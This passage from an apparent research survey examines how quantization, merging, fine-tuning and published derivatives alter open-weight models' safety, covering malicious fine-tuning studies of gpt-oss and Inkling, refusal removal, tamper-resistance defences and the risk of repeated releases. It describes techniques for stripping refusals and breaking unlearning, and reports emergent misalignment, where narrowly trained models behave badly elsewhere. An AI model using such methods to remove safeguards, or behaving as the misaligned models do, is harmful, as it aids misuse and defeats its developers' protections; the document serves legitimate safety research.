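In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion weights. In seven of the eleven 4-bit copies made with the common methods AWQ and GPTQ, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In llama.cpp's formats from 8 bits down to Q4_K_M, refusal rates judged by a language model changed by less than 3 percentage points, which fits Kaya's result for Q4_K_M.

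The two studies seem to disagree about Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied less. The studies used different prompts and mostly different rounding methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Either way, the fact that two copies are both "4-bit" is not enough to assume that a safety result for one applies to the other.

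Capability scores are more robust, with some exceptions. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that quantization usually changed general benchmark scores little but lowered scores more on hard reasoning tasks, especially for small models. An AI agent's behaviour can also change while its score stays the same. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found no detectable difference in final scores across ten comparisons of agents at 16 and 4 bits, but argues that those scores concealed damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that quantized coding agents can keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways. A tester who wants to know how a quantized agent reaches its answer therefore has to read new transcripts from that copy.

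### Merging

A merge can lose an ability that one of its parents had. With equal averaging of two models fine-tuned from the same original, the result is

original weights + ½ × first model's changes + ½ × second model's changes

so each parent contributes half of what it learned. If one parent's changes are much larger, they may dominate. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B. One learned to grade how harmful a medical request was and got 77.0 percent right. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks and refused 88.0 percent. The researchers merged them in four ways. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of jailbreaks, but none graded more than 12.9 percent of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing among four grades.

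The refusal training had changed each layer four to five times as much as the grading training, partly because it used far more data. But when the researchers trained both models on the same amount of data, no merge graded more than 20 percent correctly, and the one that graded best refused only 29 percent of jailbreaks. The experiment covers one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a good refusal score would not have told someone whether the merge could grade well enough to use as a content filter.

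People also merge a chat model with its own base version. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with two models and found that safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. Such a merge could help a malicious user more than either parent if it loses some of the chat model's refusals but keeps its skill at following instructions, which the base model lacks. The paper argues that the merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe, but this does not rule out that possibility. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of their parents do.

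### New prompts and tools

A different system prompt can change a model's safety score even if the weights stay the same. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, before any fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 1.8, 4.5 or 5.5 percent of requests, depending on the experiment. They attribute the differences to the system prompts. Within each experiment, they used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model and rewrites its prompt between tests cannot tell which change affected refusals.

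New tools, or a new program for passing their results to the model, mainly cast doubt on earlier agent test results, as the Japanese institute's two runs of GLM-5.3 showed. A tool that reads email or web pages also exposes the model to text written by strangers. If a company tested the model only on its own users' requests, it needs a new test of whether the model follows instructions hidden in such text.

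### Published derivatives of two small models

The experiments above mostly used models that researchers had altered themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, including seven derivatives from the Llama-3.2-1B family and four from the Qwen3-1.7B family. They also tested the official chat version of each, which served as the reference, and Llama's base version from before its chat training. The table shows how many points each derivative gained or lost relative to its official chat model, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

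| Derivative | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on cyber misuse | Acceptance of harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
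| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

A derivative's description is a poor guide to its safety score. The score of Sushi-Coder, a programming model, fell far more than that of the Llama copy whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. But the official Llama chat model scored only 55.8 for safety, so its score had less room to fall than a well-protected model's.

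Han and Takahashi report that the Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points of safety on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse, but they count the base version among the fine-tuned models. Without it, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points. Without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well, the remaining six models are on average 4.3 points safer on cyber misuse than the official model. Because removing one model reverses the result, the cyber misuse average is weak evidence about derivatives in general.

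Han and Takahashi chose seven well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their results do not give a reliable estimate of the average safety loss. Seven models would be too few even if they had been drawn at random, because the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a gain of about 2.5 points to a loss of 8.7. The sample does show that the safety scores of published derivatives can change by more than ten points in either direction. All four Qwen derivatives also refused more harmless requests than their parent, a pattern worth testing on a larger sample.

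The scores depend on votes by three language models, which all agreed on only 22.4 percent of the answers. Han and Takahashi treat the exact numbers as indications of direction.

#### A patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also tried to restore the lost safety without training. In each layer of the official chat model, they found the direction v that separates harmful from harmless prompts, much as one would for a linear probe. The patch replaces certain tables of weights W with

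W + λ v(vᵀW)

which strengthens the part of the layer's output that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. With λ = 0.2, that part becomes 20 percent stronger. The researchers made one patch per family and applied it unchanged to every member.

After patching, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 in the Llama family, above the official model's 55.8, and from 64.7 to 68.2 in the Qwen family. In both families, the patched models accepted about 2 points fewer harmless requests on average, and three of the Llama derivatives got worse overall. The prompts used to make the patch came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, and the researchers did not try attacks designed to defeat the patch. Someone who has the weights can also remove it.

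### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the models must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

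The best-supported explanation is that the model already has internal representations of bad characters, learned from its initial training text, and narrow training strengthens them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified several such features in a model's activations, including one for a "toxic persona", and showed that adjusting them could make the model behave better or worse.

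*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* added a more direct test. It located a set of persona directions in a model before any fine-tuning, then removed them from the activations throughout training on bad data. The trained model gave misaligned answers 0.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent without the intervention. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. These rates depend strongly on the questions asked, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

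The origin of the bad characters is less clear. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features in open-weight models to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

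After any narrow fine-tuning, a tester would have to repeat propensity tests in areas unrelated to the training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change safety in either direction. Qi and colleagues found that it weakened refusals, while *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a small amount could reverse emergent misalignment.

### When a parent's score predicts a child's

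Nobody can repeat every test on every derivative, so it would help to know which of the parent model's results are likely to hold. Results on general capability are the most predictable. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), Tamura, Yano and colleagues collected benchmark results for up to 2,934 Hugging Face models and tried to predict a model's answers from those of other models. Using the models' lineage improved the correlation between predicted and real scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. The method also worked well for new models with only ten known answers each.

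Some cognitive biases also persist through fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's. They measured 32 biases, such as giving a different answer when the same odds are worded differently. Models with the same pretrained parent had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

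Derived models can also inherit weaknesses from their parent. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, cite evidence that hostile prompts tuned on a pretrained model work better on its derivatives than prompts tuned on unrelated models. Han and Takahashi's patch worked on most of a model family, which also suggests inheritance because the patch relies on parent and derived models having similar internal directions.

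Safety scores are much harder to predict. Several studies of medical models, for example, have produced mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, scored Qwen3-8B at 5.60 and a medical model derived from it at 4.50. At 32 billion weights the drop was larger, from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also found a medical version of Qwen3-8B worse than the original on every safety measure. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), seven of 14 medical models had fewer violations than their general-purpose counterparts. In the MedGemma family, the smaller medical model was less safe than its counterpart and the larger one was safer.

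The contrast probably arises because a model acquires most of its knowledge and broad habits during its long initial training, and brief fine-tuning barely disturbs them. According to *SafeTune*, refusals depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, which training for other tasks easily overwrites. But capability is predictable only while the later training is light, as the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

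Measuring the parent model's internals may eventually improve forecasts of how its fine-tuned versions will behave. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. However, some behaviours can stay dormant until a later change, such as quantization, brings them out.

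A jailbreak that works on the parent is therefore worth trying first on the child, but the child needs a new refusal test even if the parent scored well. If about 17 percent of outcomes change between parent and child, as they did for Kaya's Llama model, that test needs about 270 prompts for a shift of five percentage points to be two standard errors from zero.

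## Estimating the most dangerous modified version

Retesting a derivative once it exists does not help a developer who has yet to decide whether to publish the weights. That developer would like to know in advance how dangerous the worst derivative could be. The question needs a limit, because somebody with unlimited resources could retrain every weight and end up with any model of the same architecture. So let B be the attack budget, meaning the data, computing power, skill and number of attempts available to whoever modifies the model. If C(v) is the dangerous capability of a version v, the quantity sought is

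C*(B) = the highest C(v) among all versions v that someone with budget B could make from the weights

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses nearly the same expression, a maximum over all attacks within a budget and over several test formats. Because the unmodified model counts as a version, C*(B) is at least the released model's own capability. C*(B) also never falls as B grows.

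### Why every test gives a lower bound

Suppose a tester makes twenty modified versions within the budget, measures them all and keeps the best score. C*(B) is the maximum over all versions that could be made within that budget, so it is at least as high as the tester's best score. It could be much higher, because the tester could never try every version. Testing more versions can raise this lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out.

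Strictly, this holds for true capability, not for a noisy score. If the twenty versions were equally capable and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the best score would be about 5.6 points too high on average, by luck. The tester should therefore retest the top-scoring version on fresh questions.

Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests. This is right in one sense, since Che and colleagues used fine-tuning to get a rough upper bound on what prompts could elicit from the unmodified model. But simulated tampering gives no upper bound on what a different modification could achieve. Such a bound would require an argument covering every modified version within the budget, including those nobody has thought of.

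The known bound can also rise after release, although the published file stays the same. People invent better training methods and write better software for running models as agents. Casper and colleagues note that training on a few examples and longer reasoning have already lifted models well above their advertised capabilities. Computing also gets cheaper. If B is a million dollars and the price of computing halves, the same budget buys twice as much training, so C*(B) may rise as well as the known bound. Experience can also lower the cost of modifying a model. Anthropic thought an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about a quarter of what Anthropic had spent.

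Testers should assume the budget of the most capable group likely to share its modified model, even if that budget is far larger than a typical criminal's. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. But if a professional team has already published a dangerous version, an ordinary user can use it without modifying anything.

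### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make dangerous versions of the model, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

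The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general capability scores stayed about the same. They then maximised its capability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not publish the resulting weights.

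The comparison models were OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They did not fine-tune the three open-weight models.

On one set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above 20 percent, the approximate expert level. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with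 a browser.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and from browsing, but the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Many of the failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking.

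#### How the results informed the release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss had before its malicious fine-tuning. They expected the release to slightly increase publicly available biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

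The margin below High may have been narrow. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, points out that o3 had already passed the expert level in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. The exception was the protocol test, so the conclusion that the model stayed below High depended heavily on that test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the model's published scores with the thresholds.

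METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though it says this process did not change its conclusions.

### Objections to the estimate

A richer or more patient attacker might have got further. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, and that their agent software was simple. METR was not asked to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights. However, OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few attackers could have matched. It also tried several other ways to improve the cyber scores, and none added more than four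 percentage points. This is evidence that those methods are nearly exhausted, but it is weaker evidence about methods nobody tried. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI also turned down a proposal to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one, because it expected little further gain.

Of the open-weight models compared, only gpt-oss had received the extra training. This makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious, because if a fine-tuned gpt-oss is barely ahead of an ordinary DeepSeek model, its lead over a fine-tuned one would probably be even smaller. But the study also underestimates how dangerous the existing open-weight models were, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

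The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts, which it can't do for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that this makes the same capability more dangerous in an open-weight model, and that such models should face a lower threshold. If they are right, showing that a model is weaker than o3 isn't enough to show that releasing it is safe. OpenAI partly addressed this by giving more weight than in earlier releases to the harm gpt-oss would add beyond what existing technology already makes possible.

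An estimate from August 2025 also cannot include techniques that came later. Wallace and colleagues suggest a few, such as dividing an attack among several agents or training the model on documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. A good reply is that by the time better techniques arrive, better open-weight models will have arrived too, and attackers will use those. One such model, Kimi K3, completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 2026, though in a different test from OpenAI's. Errors in an old estimate therefore matter less, but they still matter when the model in question is the strongest one available to download.

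### The safety gap

Removing refusals costs far less than a seven-figure training run, so it is useful to know how much danger that step alone adds. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure what they call effective dangerous capability:

accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions are mostly harmless, and the toolkit records whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal cannot lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another AI model. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when somebody removes the safeguards.

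Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70 percent of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of harmful requests. After someone removes its tendency to refuse, it answers 68 percent of the questions correctly and complies with 95 percent of harmful requests.

before: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

after: 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646

gap: 0.646 − 0.035 = 0.611

The modified copy is slightly less accurate but much more useful to a malicious person. A tester who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the modification had made the model slightly safer.

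Dombrowski and colleagues measure the two factors separately because they know of no public set of dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Their product assumes that the model is as accurate on harmful requests as on WMDP, which they admit may be too pessimistic. Guessing also inflates the product, since each question has four options and a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score 0.25. Adjusting the accuracy figures for guessing, with (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, reduces the gap in the example to about 0.515.

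#### Results by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals either by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing the weights without training. The table gives the product for biology, calculated from their accuracy and compliance figures. The last column uses the more effective method.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Weights edited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
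| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | – | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
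| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, which is true overall but not at every step. Among the Llama models, the gap is largest at 8 billion weights, because the original 8B model almost never complied while the original 70B models complied fairly often. In the Qwen family, it stops growing at 32 billion. The smallest Qwen model has no positive gap, because it complied with 74 percent of the harmful biology requests before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it less accurate and less compliant.

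The score after removal tracks model size more closely than the gap does, because larger models know more. It is also the better guide to the risk of publishing weights, since a model that never learned to refuse would have a gap of zero and could still be as dangerous as any in the table. The gap is more useful for showing how misleading a test of the original model would be.

The product doesn't capture some of the damage that fine-tuning does. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest Llama model's quality rating fell from 80 to 58 percent after fine-tuning but stayed about the same after weight editing. The largest Llama model lost only 5 points. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Training the largest Llama model on just 50 conversations with safe answers raised its compliance with harmful biology requests from 3 to 60 percent.

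Neither method is meant to teach the model anything dangerous. The scores after removal are therefore lower bounds on what can be achieved with a very small budget, and a team with OpenAI's resources should be able to reach scores at least as high.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a similar exercise for its first model, Inkling, released in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the company as more interested in customisation than in topping benchmarks, which makes the behaviour of modified copies especially relevant.

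Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company assessed Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether the models gave help with weapons and cyberattacks, and another, Apollo Research, looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous skills. The modified copies remained comparable to existing open-weight models and provided no new help with weapons or cyberattacks.

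As described, this study was less ambitious than OpenAI's. The company trained the models to comply but reports no attempt to make them better at biology or hacking. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also gives its conclusions but no scores, so readers can't tell how close the modified copies came to the strongest open-weight models.

The company's main test was whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. It concluded that this was unlikely, partly because people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous fields. But it says that finding a model does not advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient". A model can be easier to misuse without being more capable. The company says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility could have this effect.

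### When every release raises the baseline

Thinking Machines assessed what is usually called marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives. The size of that risk depends on which alternative is used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that an open release can also be compared with offering the same model only through an API. By that comparison, Inkling might add more risk. Companies have not settled on one baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their use of marginal risk as inconsistent.

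There is a strong argument for comparing a new model with those already public. If an equally dangerous model is a free download, withholding a second one prevents little harm and gives up whatever good it would have done. The trouble comes from applying the test again and again. Suppose the most dangerous open-weight model scores 40 on some scale, society can cope with models up to 60, and every developer publishes only if its model adds no more than 3 points. After seven releases the score could be

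40 + 7 × 3 = 61

and no developer has broken the rule. *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step.

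One reckless release can do the same damage faster. If a company publishes a model that scores 58, every other developer may publish one that scores 61 the next day, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the standard for the rest.

Tests may also be too coarse to detect a small improvement. If two models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A real increase of 3 points would usually not be statistically significant, and neither would another 3-point increase from one version to the next.

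Estimating how much danger a release adds requires subtracting the score of the most dangerous modified version of each existing model from that of the new model. Testers have only a lower bound for each score, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. If fine-tuning raises the new model's score to 50 and an old model's to 48, the release seems to add 2 points. Better methods might raise the new model's score to 65 but the old one's only to 50, which would mean the release adds 15.

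A fixed ceiling, applied alongside the comparison with other models, would stop the gradual increase. The ceiling could be raised later, because better defences can increase the level of capability that society can absorb. Tse and colleagues take this view and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Agreeing on a number is harder, and little of that discussion is public. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed its thresholds.

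### What further training added to GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3, which shares its base with GLM-5.2, moved the baseline a long way in one step. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 credits all of the gains to post-training, the training that follows the long initial run on general text, and gives these results:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
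| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 |

These are the developer's own figures, but the Japanese institute's corrected test found a similar rise on ExploitBench.

Someone estimating how dangerous a modified version of GLM-5.2 could be in June 2026 would probably have removed its refusals and run ExploitBench. Removing the refusals would have barely changed the score, because GLM-5.2 did not refuse such tasks in CAISI's tests. The estimate would have been about 24 percent. Two months later, Z.ai presented a model from the same base that scored 54.4 percent, so the estimate would have been much too low for a developer with a budget as large as Z.ai's.

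The weak point in this inference is that Z.ai may have started from an unpublished checkpoint that was easier to train than the published GLM-5.2. In that case, an outsider starting from the published weights might have needed more training to get as far. Constellation Research describes GLM-5.3 as post-trained on GLM-5.2, but the model card mentions only a shared base.

Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, as Axios reported at the launch, but according to the model card, its cyber capability grew faster than Z.ai expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai had not intended such a large gain in exploiting flaws, as opposed to finding them. If the developer was surprised while watching its own training, a tester with only the earlier checkpoint had little chance of predicting the jump.

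Unlike GLM-5.2, gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI trained it for cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues had thought this unsurprising because gpt-oss had already received extensive training as an agent. But GLM-5.2 was also a finished product with plenty of post-training, and it still had a lot of room to improve. A likely explanation is that Z.ai trained for long, complex work in general, whereas OpenAI's cyber training consisted mostly of hacking puzzles. Many of gpt-oss's failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which broader training might have corrected. The models and tests differ too much to be sure, but the comparison suggests that malicious fine-tuning should include training for general agent skills as well as for the dangerous field.

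Few attackers could repeat what Z.ai did. A developer has engineers who know the model, software already built to train it, large computing clusters and unpublished data from earlier runs. It also has the resources to try again after failed attempts. Z.ai's launch announcement, quoted by Constellation Research, describes training environments that cover a broad range of professional work and are designed around how engineers and researchers work. Building such environments takes many specialists, whom a criminal group with a million dollars' worth of rented chips would still lack, though a state might have them.

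The next large jump in hacking ability may therefore come from a legitimate company that wants a model that is better at programming. The company could take somebody else's open weights, train the model for long software projects and publish the result, without meaning to improve its hacking. OpenAI's threat model covered dangerous skills that arise as a by-product of harmless training, but only within the budget OpenAI had assumed.

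Outsiders can make up part of the difference by training on data generated by newer models. Thinking Machines did this openly when it trained Inkling. Axios reports that the last phase of training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. An attacker could improve an old checkpoint the same way, but anyone who can run a stronger open-weight model would usually find it easier to misuse that model directly.

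## Tamper resistance: training that survives modification

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives every change that someone could make within an attack budget B. With such a safeguard, one test of the published checkpoint would cover every derivative made within that budget and put an upper bound on C*(B), the capability of the most dangerous version the budget allows. Testing alone can only give a lower bound.

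A claim of tamper resistance means little until it names the safeguard, the attacks, the budget and the general ability that the model keeps. Let θ be the published weights and a(θ) the weights after an attack a. Let H be a score for harmful behaviour or knowledge and U a score for general ability. The claim is then

for every attack a of the named kinds that costs at most B: if U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ), then H(a(θ)) ≤ h

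The condition on U excludes attacks that make a model comply with every request but ruin it. The developer also has to state how much the safeguard itself reduced the model's general ability, because a useless model would easily satisfy the formula.

A full claim would read like this invented example: "If someone fine-tunes all the weights or an adapter for up to 1,000 steps, with 16 harmful examples per step and any learning rate, the model answers at most 10 percent of harmful requests, unless it has lost more than a tenth of its general knowledge score. Adding the safeguard lowered that score by one point." Few published claims are this specific.

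### Simulating the attack during training

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during safety training and adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the training as two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop plays the attacker. In its simplest form, it starts from a copy φ of the weights and takes K steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers:

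φ₀ = θ

φₖ₊₁ = φₖ − η ∇L_harm(φₖ)

Here L_harm is low when the model gives harmful answers, ∇L_harm is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. The outer loop plays the developer and changes the original weights θ to

minimise: average of L_resist(φ_K) over the simulated attacks + λ L_retain(θ)

L_resist is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. L_retain is low when the original model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations remain close to their values before the safeguard. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.

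TAR trains only against simulated attacks, and long attacks take a lot of compute to simulate. When Kuo and colleagues made their own TAR models, they used 750 outer steps with 4 to 16 inner steps each. A real attacker can run hundreds or thousands of steps, so the method depends on resistance to short attacks carrying over to long ones.

SEAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for harmless ones. Fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

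### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning aims to remove information from a model, whether or not the model would refuse to share it. A developer trains the finished model on two sets of text, one whose content it should lose and one whose content it should keep. In circuit breaking, for example, training pushes the model's activations on the first set away from their original values and holds those on the second set in place.

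Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks recovered most of the biology knowledge that one model had apparently lost. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Even if unlearning did erase a fact, a user could supply it in the prompt.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, because each step trains on a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 5,000 examples take 313 steps.

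### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) used different data filters to train several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. To build the filters, they had a language model extract technical terms from thousands of biology papers related to biological threats.

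The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed suspicious documents to a small classifier for a second check and removed only 5.0 percent. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

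The table shows the scores before any attack. The biology questions come from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. A model that guessed would get about 25 percent of them right.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
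| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

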